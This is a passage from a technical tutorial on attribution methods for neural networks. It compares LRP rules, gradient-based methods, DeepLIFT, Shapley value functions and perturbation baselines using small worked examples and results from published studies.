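The superscript − keeps only negative values. Here α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0, and α = 1 with β = 0 gives the z+ rule. Bach and colleagues wrote the second term with a plus sign and required α + β = 1, as does *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). A setting copied from one paper to another may therefore need the sign of β changed.

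*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) lists LRP-αβ among the rules that conserve the total from layer to layer. LRP-αβ does this only where a neuron has contributions of both signs. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output of the minimum network gives 6 to h1 and −3 to h2. h1 has no negative contributions, so the β term is zero and x1 receives 2 × 6 = 12 from h1. Unless the software makes an exception for neurons like h1, the final scores are 6 and 3, which add up to 9 for an output of 3.

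A newer rule, LRP-γ, increases positive weights by replacing each weight w with w + γ·w⁺. It matches LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. The minimum network's scores are (0, 3) at γ = 0, (1.70, 1.30) at γ = 0.25 and (2.68, 0.32) at γ = 1. Each pair sums to 3, so conservation is no basis for choosing among them.

In practice, people mix rules. Samek and colleagues use LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output of an image network, and the z+ rule for the convolutional layers below. Their reason is that the separate positive and negative effects of single pixels are hard to identify through many nonlinear layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that LRP-ε has worked well for text and that the z+ rule has no setting to tune. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* objects that the other rules need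 new settings or mixtures for each dataset.

Samek and colleagues also give a theoretical derivation of some of the rules. They treat each active ReLU neuron as a linear function and measure its inputs' contributions from a reference point. LRP-0 corresponds to a reference point at zero, LRP-ε to one slightly closer to the actual activations, and LRP-γ to a different one again. On this view, choosing a rule means choosing a reference point for every neuron. The derivation explains what each rule assumes, but not which reference point is right for a given network.

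### Slopes multiplied by inputs

*Gradient × input* multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it:

score of feature i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The chain rule gives the slope for each input by multiplying the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each path to the output, then adding the products. At (5, 3), both ReLUs in the minimum network are active, so each has a slope of 1. There are two paths from x1. The one through h1 contributes 1 and the one through h2 contributes −1, so the slope for x1 is 0. The single path from x2 passes through two weights of −1, so the slope for x2 is 1. The scores are therefore 5 × 0 = 0 for x1 and 3 × 1 = 3 for x2.

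*Integrated Gradients* uses the average slope along a straight line from the baseline x̄ to the input:

score of feature i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̄ + t·(x − x̄)) dt

On the line from (0, 0) to (5, 3), x1 is always larger than x2, so the slopes stay at 0 and 1 and the scores are again 0 and 3. Shapley values differ because computing them involves switching the inputs on one at a time, which includes a case that isn't on the line, where x2 is already 3 and x1 is still 0.

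Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness when the integral is exact, but software approximates the integral using the slope at a limited number of points. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, the exact score is 2. Splitting the line from 0 to 12 into either 5 or 10 equal intervals and using the slope at the middle of each gives 2.4, while 100 intervals give 2.04. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found comparable results with 5 and 10 intervals and took this as a sign that more intervals would not help. That is reasonable evidence for their digits, but in this example the same comparison would miss a 20% error, which one could catch by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output.

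### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

To find the differences that it propagates, DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline. For each step it computes a *multiplier*, the contribution of an input's difference divided by the size of that difference. The multiplier for a linear step is the weight. For a nonlinear function f, the Rescale rule uses the ratio of the two changes:

multiplier = [ f(z) − f(z̄) ] / (z − z̄)

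Here z is the value going into the function and z̄ is its value at the baseline. Multipliers combine along paths as slopes do. An input's score is its total multiplier times x_i − x̄_i, and the bias gets no score because it is the same in both runs.

The network whose output stops rising when its inputs add up to 1 shows the benefit. Its equations are h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and output = 1 − h. When both inputs are 1, the ReLU is off and its slope is 0, so gradient × input gives both features a score of 0. But between the baseline and the input, the value going into the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the value coming out falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is ½. Each feature therefore has a multiplier of (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½ and a score of 0.5, which is also its Shapley value.

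In the minimum network, every activation at the baseline is 0. The ratios are 5/5 for h1 and 2/2 for h2, the same as the slopes, so Rescale also gives 0 and 3.

### The same chain rule with different slopes

Ancona and colleagues explain why these methods agree so often. They prove that LRP-ε, with ε small enough to neglect, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both follow the chain rule with a different number in place of each nonlinear function's slope f′(z):

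| Method | In place of the slope | Multiply the result by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z), unchanged | x_i |
| LRP-ε | f(z) / z | x_i |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | [f(z) − f(z̄)] / (z − z̄) | x_i − x̄_i |

The proof for LRP works backwards one layer at a time. Suppose that the relevance of neuron k equals its activation a_k times some number c_k, as it does at the output, where c_k is 1. LRP then gives neuron j the share

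(a_j·w_jk / z_k) · a_k·c_k = a_j · [ w_jk · f(z_k)/z_k · c_k ]

because a_k = f(z_k). The relevance of j is again its activation times a number, and that number is c_k extended by one weight and one ratio. Repeating the step all the way down gives the input times a modified gradient.

For a ReLU, the ratio f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, which equals the slope. LRP-ε is therefore the same as gradient × input in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. This holds even with biases, if the denominator includes them. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases, where the two versions of the denominator are identical.

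LRP-ε also matches Rescale with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinear function outputs 0 at 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores in a ReLU network without biases, because scaling all the inputs down together doesn't switch any neuron on or off, so the slopes stay the same along the line from the zero baseline to the input. The minimum network meets all these conditions. The four methods are therefore equivalent on this network, and their matching scores of (0, 3) give no extra evidence that x1 is unimportant.

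The methods give different scores with other nonlinear functions. A single tanh neuron with an input of 2 outputs 0.96, but its slope there is only 0.07 because tanh levels off at 1. Gradient × input therefore gives a score of 0.14, whereas LRP-ε and Rescale with a zero baseline give the full 0.96. The sigmoid is a bad case for LRP-ε because it outputs 0.5 at 0. At z = 0.01, the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus functions, and they suspected that large ratios like this one were the cause.

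### Products of features

Rescale divides changes correctly at functions with a single input. A product has two, and the ordinary chain rule counts their joint effect twice. Ancona and colleagues give the example

h = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2)

At (3, 2) both factors are 2 and the output is 4, while at the baseline (0, 0) the output is 0. The ratio for the first ReLU is 2/3, because its input rose from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The ratio for the second is 1. With the product's slopes left as they are, each factor's multiplier is the value of the other factor, and the scores are:

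- x1: 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4
- x2: 2 × 1 × 2 = 4

These scores add up to 8, but the output is 4. Integrated Gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to 4. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT included a rule for products, in which each factor's multiplier is the other factor's baseline value plus half of that other factor's change. Shrikumar and colleagues derived the rule by splitting the joint term equally between the two factors. Here it gives each factor a multiplier of 1 and a score of 2.

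Products are common in practice. An LSTM, a type of network for sequences, multiplies its signals by "gates" that control how much passes through. Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale without a product rule diverged from Integrated Gradients on an LSTM that classified film reviews. The attention layers of language models also multiply activations together and need their own rules.

### RevealCancel and the Shapley answer

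Shrikumar and colleagues used the minimum network to show what Rescale misses. In h2, x2 cancels part of x1's contribution, but it can only do so because x1 is there. Their second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive changes going into a nonlinear function, Δ⁺, from the negative ones, Δ⁻. It measures the effect of each group with and without the other and averages the two:

positive part = ½[ f(z̄ + Δ⁺) − f(z̄) ] + ½[ f(z̄ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − f(z̄ + Δ⁻) ]

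negative part = ½[ f(z̄ + Δ⁻) − f(z̄) ] + ½[ f(z̄ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − f(z̄ + Δ⁺) ]

For h2, z̄ is 0, x1 supplies Δ⁺ = 5 and x2 supplies Δ⁻ = −3:

- positive part: ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 3.5
- negative part: ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = −1.5

The two parts add up to 2, the activation of h2. The output is h1 − h2, and h1's activation of 5 comes entirely from x1. The scores are therefore 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 for x1 and 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5 for x2, the same as the Shapley values.

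The agreement is exact because RevealCancel computes the Shapley values of the two groups at each nonlinear function, and each group in h2 contains just one input. The only later step is a subtraction, which preserves Shapley values because they are linear. With a third input, the scores can differ from the Shapley values. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3) at (1, 3, 2), RevealCancel groups x1 and x2 and divides the group's share in proportion to their sizes. It gives 0.75, 2.25 and −1, whereas the Shapley values are 0.83, 2.33 and −1.17.

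| Method, zero baseline, input (5, 3) | Minimum network: x1, x2 | Reversed network: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Gradient × input | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| z+ rule | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Shrikumar and colleagues tested for the same problem in simulated DNA. They inserted short patterns called GATA1 and TAL1 into random sequences and trained a network on tasks that included recognising sequences with both. This task requires two things at once, as the minimum network does. In sequences with both patterns, Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale occasionally gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

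But using RevealCancel in every layer made the maps noisier. The reversed network's second neuron, ReLU(x2 − x1), shows how that can happen. It outputs 0 at both the baseline and the input, so Rescale passes nothing through it, but RevealCancel gives it a positive part of 1.5 and a negative part of −1.5. This hidden cancellation matters in the minimum function, but it may only be noise in a neuron that detects a DNA pattern when the pattern is absent. Shrikumar and colleagues got the cleanest results on the DNA by keeping Rescale in the convolutional layers, but on handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse.

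### Cost

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, and Samek and colleagues say that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second. DeepLIFT needs an extra forward pass for each baseline, and Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for each point it uses on the line from the baseline to the input. For all three methods, the number of passes does not depend on how many features the input has. RISE, by comparison, needs thousands of runs for one image.

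Unlike sampling, propagating contributions backwards requires the software to access every operation inside the network and apply the right rule to each.

### When the software uses the wrong slope

The modified chain rule makes these methods easy to program. Ancona and colleagues implement LRP-ε in TensorFlow with a five-line function that replaces the slope of a nonlinear function with its output divided by its input. TensorFlow's ordinary gradient calculation then applies the rest of the chain rule. But the software only replaces the slope for operations on its list. Any other nonlinear operation keeps its ordinary slope, and the program still returns a full set of scores.

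tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, part of the documentation for a genomics library, works through a case. The network is a BPNet model, which reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts how much a protein called GATA2 binds there and how the binding is distributed. The check is one subtraction:

sum error = (sum of the scores) − [ f(x) − f(baseline) ]

The library averages DeepLIFT scores over 20 baselines, each a shuffled copy of the sequence. For the total amount of binding, the sum error was below 0.0000002 for every baseline. For the distribution, the errors ranged from 0.66 to 1.40 because the software treated a custom operation, which multiplied the logits by their softmax probabilities, as linear. Registering the operation as nonlinear reduced all the errors to below 0.000001.

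The faulty maps looked plausible. For a strong binding site, they highlighted the right letters but scored them much too high. For a weaker site, the faulty map highlighted the pattern, but the corrected map did not. The network predicted almost no binding peak for that sequence, so anyone relying on the faulty map would have overestimated the site's effect. Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, produced the same faulty scores without a warning.

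The check is easy to get wrong. Captum's built-in version reported errors of 2.3 to 3.8 for correct scores because it ran after an adjustment for the way DNA is encoded. One has to compute the sum before any such adjustment and separately for each baseline, since averaging the multipliers first also makes the check invalid. Rounding causes small errors too, which reached about 0.0001 on a graphics processor and fell to around 10⁻¹⁶ with double-precision numbers. tangermeme's rule of thumb is that an unregistered operation routinely causes errors above 0.01, while rounding errors usually stay below 0.001. Rerunning a few cases in double precision distinguishes the two, because only rounding errors shrink.

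Rescale becomes numerically unstable when a value barely differs from its baseline, because it divides one tiny number by another. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the standard remedy of using the ordinary slope there, since the ratio approaches it as the difference shrinks, and tangermeme's code does this when the difference is below 0.000001. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, one can avoid the division by computing gradient × input.

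A sum check suits only methods that should satisfy completeness. LRP-ε loses some relevance to ε by design, and LRP-0 loses or gains some through the biases, so a mismatch with either method isn't necessarily a bug.

### LRP for any architecture

Most LRP software attaches its rules to whole modules, such as a convolution or an attention layer, so each new kind of module needs a new rule. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead attach the rules to basic operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications. Their system, DynamicLRP, works through the computation graph, the record of operations that a library like PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients.

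That record leaves out some of the values LRP needs. For c = a + b, both slopes are 1 regardless of a and b, so PyTorch doesn't store a and b, but LRP needs both values to divide the relevance of c between them. DynamicLRP puts a placeholder, called a promise, at the addition and continues down the graph until it reaches stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and carries the shares forward through the operations it has already passed. This avoids modifying the network or going back over the graph.

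DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for images, text and audio. Lee and Millan Arias tested its maps by blurring pixels or patches from most to least important and in the reverse order, then measuring the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area is better. On the VGG16 image network, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, against 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. It was slower, at 22 images per second against 29, and used more memory, at 2.3 GB against 1.4 GB. On a vision transformer, it matched the 1.46 scored by AttnLRP, a version of LRP built for attention, and ran faster, at 9.7 images per second against 6.0.

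An operation is covered if a rule exists for it, but the scores still depend on which rule is used. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. Applying this rule to every sum in the minimum network splits the output of 3 into 2.14 for h1 and 0.86 for h2, whereas LRP-0 gives 5 and −2. The final scores of 2.68 for x1 and 0.32 for x2 still add up to 3, but nearly all the credit has moved to x1, which LRP-0 scores at zero.

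## Choosing what replaces a missing feature

The worked examples so far replaced every missing feature with zero. In practice, the replacement usually comes from data, which is one way data affect an attribution map after training has fixed the parameters.

### Three value functions

The replacement determines the value function v(S). Let x_S be the input's values for the features in S, and let R be the remaining features.

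The *single-baseline* value function takes all its replacements from one input b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The baseline could be all zeros, the average of the training inputs or a blurred copy of the image.

The *interventional* value function uses a sample of n real inputs, the background data, and averages the outputs:

v(S) = (1/n) · Σ f(x_S, b_R), summed over the background inputs b

Each background input fills in the missing values regardless of whether they fit the values already there. Many papers call this version "marginal".

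The *conditional* value function, also called "observational", averages over inputs that match x on the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here X is a random input from the data. If a patient's height is present and weight is missing, the interventional version fills in the weights of all patients in the sample. The conditional version uses only the weights of patients with that height. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

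All three appear in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It defines SHAP values with the conditional version, then simplifies it because it is hard to compute. Assuming independent features gives the interventional version, and also assuming a linear predictor gives a single baseline, the average input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) point out in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* that the original SHAP paper aims for conditional values but calculates interventional ones.

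### Credit for an unused input

A simple predictor shows the difference. Let f(x1, x2) = x2, so the predictor ignores x1. The background data are (0, 0) and (4, 4), equally likely, and the input to explain is (4, 4).

| Features kept | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | average of f(0, 0) and f(4, 4) = 2 | 2 |
| x1 only | average of f(4, 0) and f(4, 4) = 2 | f(4, 4) = 4 |
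| x2 only | average of f(0, 4) and f(4, 4) = 4 | f(4, 4) = 4 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

The interventional Shapley values are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. The conditional values are 1 and 1, so x1 gets half the credit even though the predictor never uses it. This happens because knowing that x1 is 4 also tells us that x2 is 4, and whichever feature comes first in the order gets credit for that information.

If the predictor is instead f(x1, x2) = x1, the interventional scores become (2, 0), but the conditional scores are still (1, 1). The conditional scores depend only on the outputs at (0, 0) and (4, 4), where the two predictors agree. The interventional scores also use the outputs at (4, 0) and (0, 4), where the predictors disagree, although these inputs never occur in the data.

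### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither interventional nor conditional scores are right in general. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because they credit only features the predictor uses, while conditional scores are "true to the data" because they follow the correlations between features.

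Their examples use linear models, in which the interventional Shapley value of feature i is simply

φi = βi · (xi − μi)

where βi is the feature's weight and μi its average. Conditional scores share credit between correlated features. Take the predictor x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that have mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, both versions give 1, 2 and 3. Now suppose that x2 and x3 have a correlation of ρ. Learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected value of x3 from 0 to ρ, so x2 earns 2 + 3ρ if it comes before x3. If it comes after x3, it earns only 2 − 2ρ. The average is 2 + ρ/2, and the same calculation gives x3 a score of 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5.

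Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in each order, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, since the interventional value, βi · (xi − μi), is the amount by which the log odds fall when feature i moves to its average. The example also shows that a conditional score can lead an applicant to try to change a feature that has no effect on the decision. But neither ranking accounts for whether the applicant can change a feature, or whether changing it would also change others.

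The biology example uses gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores placed more of the true genes above any given cutoff in the ranking, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. For a biologist choosing genes to test, such a ranking is more useful than an exact account of one model's weights.

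The same experiment also suggests a faster solution, which is to replace Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Interventional scores for an Elastic Net model did about as well as conditional scores for Lasso. Tuning and fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. At least for linear models, it seems better to spread credit over correlated features through the choice of model than through the attribution method.

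### The case against each choice

The main objection to conditional scores is that they give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI), so its interventional score was 0. The conditional scores made BMI look important and lowered the importance of the other features. They suggest that this could help to detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature through its correlations with others, though they note that one could also check the correlations directly. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected feature. A conditional score can't show whether the model uses a feature, because a feature that it uses and a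 correlated one that it ignores can get the same score.

Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. If none of an input's values occurs anywhere else in the data, the only matching example is the input itself. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same score, whatever the predictor does. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to data on 442 diabetes patients, the scores of all ten features became identical. They also tried counting near matches, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the two settings gave different scores and there was no clear way to choose between them.

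*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) extends KernelSHAP to dependent features. It argues that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. This is true if the goal is the conditional value. By that standard, the scores (0, 2) for the predictor f = x2 are wrong, although they describe exactly what f computes.

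Interventional scores have a different weakness because they rely on unrealistic inputs. A predictor trained only on (0, 0) and (4, 4) could output almost anything at (4, 0). How much this matters seems to depend on the type of predictor. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested partial dependence curves, which plot the interventional v(S) for one feature at a time. They added up the curves and measured how much of the variance in a model's predictions the sum reproduced. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, the sum reproduced about 89% and 91% for two kinds of tree ensemble, but only 54% for a neural network and 62% for a support vector machine. They suggest, but did not test, that trees can only return values learned from real data, while the smoother models extrapolate to extreme outputs.

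### Marginal and conditional TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm for computing the Shapley values of decision trees. It has an interventional setting and a "path-dependent" one. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use the interventional setting by default. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer compared the two settings on 13 real datasets, using gradient boosting and random forests and 20 random splits into training and test data. They drew a curve for each feature by averaging its scores within ranges of its value. They then added up the curves and measured how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on the test data.

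The marginal (interventional) and conditional versions were indistinguishable. With a fitted weight for each curve, the marginal version had an R² of 0.814 for gradient boosting and 0.857 for random forests, and the conditional version had 0.813 and 0.859. The overall difference was 0.0003 (p = 0.78) with the fitted weights and 0.0004 (p = 0.92) without them.

The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values can still matter, because the test measures whether the scores add up to the right predictions, which they can do even if the credit goes to different features. For f = x2, the interventional scores are (0, 2) at the input (4, 4) and (0, −2) at (0, 0), while the conditional scores are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding either method's scores to the average output of 2 gives the correct predictions, 4 and 0.

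The path-dependent setting also only roughly approximates the conditional value function. When a tree splits on a missing feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. A tree for f = x2 splits only on x2, so knowing x1 doesn't change the estimate, and the scores are (0, 2), the same as the interventional ones. The benchmark therefore compared two settings of one program, and its result doesn't extend to conditional Shapley values in general.

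In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets. Conditional scores spread credit over more features than marginal ones did, and changed more when the input changed slightly. Some of this difference may be approximation error. The researchers trained a model to predict the Shapley values, and its top feature matched the one from a direct calculation 80% of the time for marginal scores but only 63% for conditional ones.

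They also showed the scores to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. But compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional scores and 1.11 times as high with marginal scores. Users may trust scores more because of the value function, even when the scores don't help them decide correctly.

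### The minimum network with new background data

So far, only the Shapley values have had a choice of replacement, but propagation methods can depend on it just as much. Take the minimum network at (5, 3) and replace the zero baseline with two background inputs, (0, 0) and (6, 6). The interventional value function becomes:

- neither feature: (0 + 6)/2 = 3
- x1 only: the average of min(5, 0) and min(5, 6), which is 2.5
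- x2 only: the average of min(0, 3) and min(6, 3), which is 1.5
- both: 3

The Shapley value of x1 is ½(2.5 − 3) + ½(3 − 1.5) = 0.5, and that of x2 is ½(1.5 − 3) + ½(3 − 2.5) = −0.5. With the zero baseline, both values were 1.5. The values now add up to 0 because the output of 3 equals the average output for the background data.

With the zero baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gave x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 3. With (6, 6) as the baseline, h1 falls from 6 to 5 and h2 rises from 0 to 2. Both ratios are still 1, so the multipliers remain 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. But x2 is now 3 below its baseline value, so its score is −3. Averaging the scores over the two baselines gives 0 for both features.

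| Method, input (5, 3) | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (6, 6) | Average of the two scores | Baseline (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −2.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 0, 3 | 0, −3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −2.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

No parameter changed, and neither did the input, yet the scores changed in both families. Dependence on data is therefore not peculiar to sampling.

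LRP-0 and gradient × input have no baseline to set, so they still give 0 and 3. Both implicitly treat zero as absence. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that a temperature should get the same score whether it is recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If a predictor takes a temperature in Celsius and outputs it unchanged, gradient × input gives a score of 20 at 20°C. If the input is in Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68°F, the slope is 5/9 and the score is 37.8, although the output is still 20. With an explicit baseline, the user can convert the baseline from 0°C to 32°F and get a score of 20 in both units.

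### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to approximate Shapley values. The original 2017 version used the average of the background inputs as the baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee instead run DeepLIFT once for each background input and average the scores. The two calculations can differ for a nonlinear network. In the minimum network, the average of the two background inputs is (3, 3), and the Shapley values for that baseline are 0 and 0 instead of 0.5 and −0.5.

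Averaging the scores is correct for any network, because the interventional value function is an average of single-baseline ones and Shapley values are linear. The approximation comes from using Rescale instead of the Shapley values for each baseline. Rescale is exact if every part of the network is linear, but otherwise it can introduce an error that more background data won't remove. In the minimum network, Rescale gives (0, 0) where the Shapley values are (0.5, −0.5), whereas RevealCancel matches them. Treating DeepSHAP scores as conditional Shapley values also requires the features to be independent.

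Chen, Lundberg and Lee show why many baselines can be better than one. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and compared an all-black baseline with 1,000 random training images. A black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline, so it always scores 0, however much the classifier relies on it. Averaging over the training images as baselines gave dark pixels a large share of the attribution. Integrated Gradients and the sampling method IME had the same bias with a black baseline.

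The background data also determine which comparison the scores describe. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a neural network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and gender were very important when they compared him with the general population. When they compared him with other older men, gender no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Both sets of scores can be correct, but only the second is much use to a doctor who wants to know how this patient differs from others like him.

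### Five replacements for a patch of water

For images, it can be hard to say what absence looks like at all. In July 2026, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested this on a network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images. They trained and evaluated it on about 450 hand-labelled images of eleven floods. To score a patch, they replaced it and measured how far the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the area that the network had labelled as water. They tried patches of 8 × 8, 32 × 32 and 128 × 128 pixels and five replacements:

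- the lowest pixel value in the image channel
- the average value of the background, meaning everything that isn't water
- a constant drawn at random from the range of values around the patch
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in a random order

Replacing missing features with the lowest value gave mostly positive scores everywhere, with higher scores for the background than for the water. Water is dark in radar images, so this replacement makes dry land look like water.

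With the background average, water supported the prediction in images with wide rivers, and the background counted against it. In images that were almost entirely water, the water counted against the prediction. The random constant and the patch from another image gave similar maps, probably because most of the pixels they draw on are background.

Shuffling the pixels mainly highlighted the boundaries between water and land. In the wide-river images, it also reversed the signs, so water counted against the prediction and the background supported it. The network and the images were the same each time, so an analyst who saw only one of these maps could have drawn the opposite conclusion about what the network was using from an analyst who saw another.

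Schlegel and Hänsch then ran a deletion test like the one for RISE, but tracked the overlap between the predicted and actual water, where a quick drop is again a good sign. For the lowest-value maps, the overlap stayed near 0.8 at first and the area under the curve was typically above 0.7. For shuffling, the area was near 0.7 in scenes with a lot of water and near 0.3 in the others. The background average did well where it ranked water first. In the wide-river images, its overlap fell to about 0.3 after the first 30% of removals.

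This test needs a replacement too. When Schlegel and Hänsch tried random noise, the network classified it as water regardless of what it replaced, so they replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value. They also warn that shuffling may have scored well for the wrong reason, because it breaks up small patches of water and their boundaries. No replacement was best in every scene, so it makes more sense to choose one based on the question being studied, such as whether the network would still predict water if this patch were land, or if its pixels were in a different order.

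### Input values, background data and training data

Testing each kind of sensitivity to data requires a different experiment.

One can test sensitivity to the input's values by changing the input while keeping the predictor and background data fixed. For example, if f = x2 and the background data are (0, 0) and (4, 4), raising x2 from 4 to 5 raises its interventional score from 2 to 3. One can test sensitivity to the background data by changing it while keeping the input and predictor fixed, as with the minimum network above.

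The training data affect an attribution map mainly through the parameters, so testing the data's influence means retraining the predictor. Suppose the training set contains only (0, 0) with a target of 0 and (4, 4) with a target of 4. The predictors f = x1 and f = x2 both fit it perfectly. Adding the example (4, 0) with a target of 0 would rule out f = x1, but no attribution map of the finished predictor can show that this example ruled it out.

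Background data is easy to confuse with training data because people often draw it from the training set. Deleting an example from the background data can change the scores immediately, but deleting it from the training set doesn't change the predictor until someone retrains it. Retraining can also change the ranking of correlated features that have equal effects, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that switching from marginal to conditional SHAP doesn't prevent this.

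## Testing whether a map depends on the parameters

Propagation uses a network's weights, but its maps do not necessarily reveal them. Two tests check how a map depends on the parameters. The *reweighting test* changes parameters so that the function changes, and the map should change too. The *rewiring test* changes the calculation inside the network but keeps the function, and a map that describes the function should stay the same.

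### Changing the function

The reweighting test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for one input.
2. Change one or more parameters.
3. Run the predictor again, on this input and some others, to confirm that the function has changed.
4. Compute the map again with the same input, baseline and method, and compare the two maps.

In the minimum network, changing h2's output weight from −1 to −0.5 raises the output at (5, 3) from 3 to 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. Whenever x1 is the larger input, the network now returns the average of the two inputs instead of the smaller one. At (5, 3), the slope for x1 rises from 0 to 0.5 and the slope for x2 falls from 1 to 0.5.

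The change moves credit from x2 to x1 under both methods. LRP-0 gives 5 to h1 and −1 to h2, and h2's share divides into −2.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, so the scores are 2.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2. For the Shapley values, the output with x1 alone is now 2.5 instead of 0. The value of x1 is therefore ½ × 2.5 + ½ × 4 = 3.25, and that of x2 is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.5 = 0.75.

The z+ rule gives 4 and 0 because h1 is still the only positive contributor. Heatmap software usually rescales scores before colouring them, so (4, 0) and (3, 0) produce the same picture.

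Changing the output weight of h2 can change the size and sign of the map, but x2's score is always 0. The input x2 connects only to h2, with a negative weight, so the z+ rule passes everything that h1 and h2 receive to x1. With an output weight of 0.5 for h2, the output is 6 and the scores are 6 and 0. With a weight of −3, the output is −1 and the scores are −1 and 0.

### Keeping the function

The rewiring test needs two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The reversed network from earlier, ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), also returns the smaller input. It has the same number of neurons as the original, so changing the weights into the two hidden neurons is enough to produce it.

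| Method, zero baseline, input (5, 3) | Original, output 3 | h2's weight changed, output 4 | Reversed, output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | 3, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 3 |
| LRP-0 | 0, 3 | 2.5, 1.5 | 0, 3 |
| Shapley values | 1.5, 1.5 | 3.25, 0.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The z+ rule fails both tests because its map stays the same when the network's function changes, and flips even when the function is unchanged. The map depends on the parameters, but not in a way that shows what the network computes.

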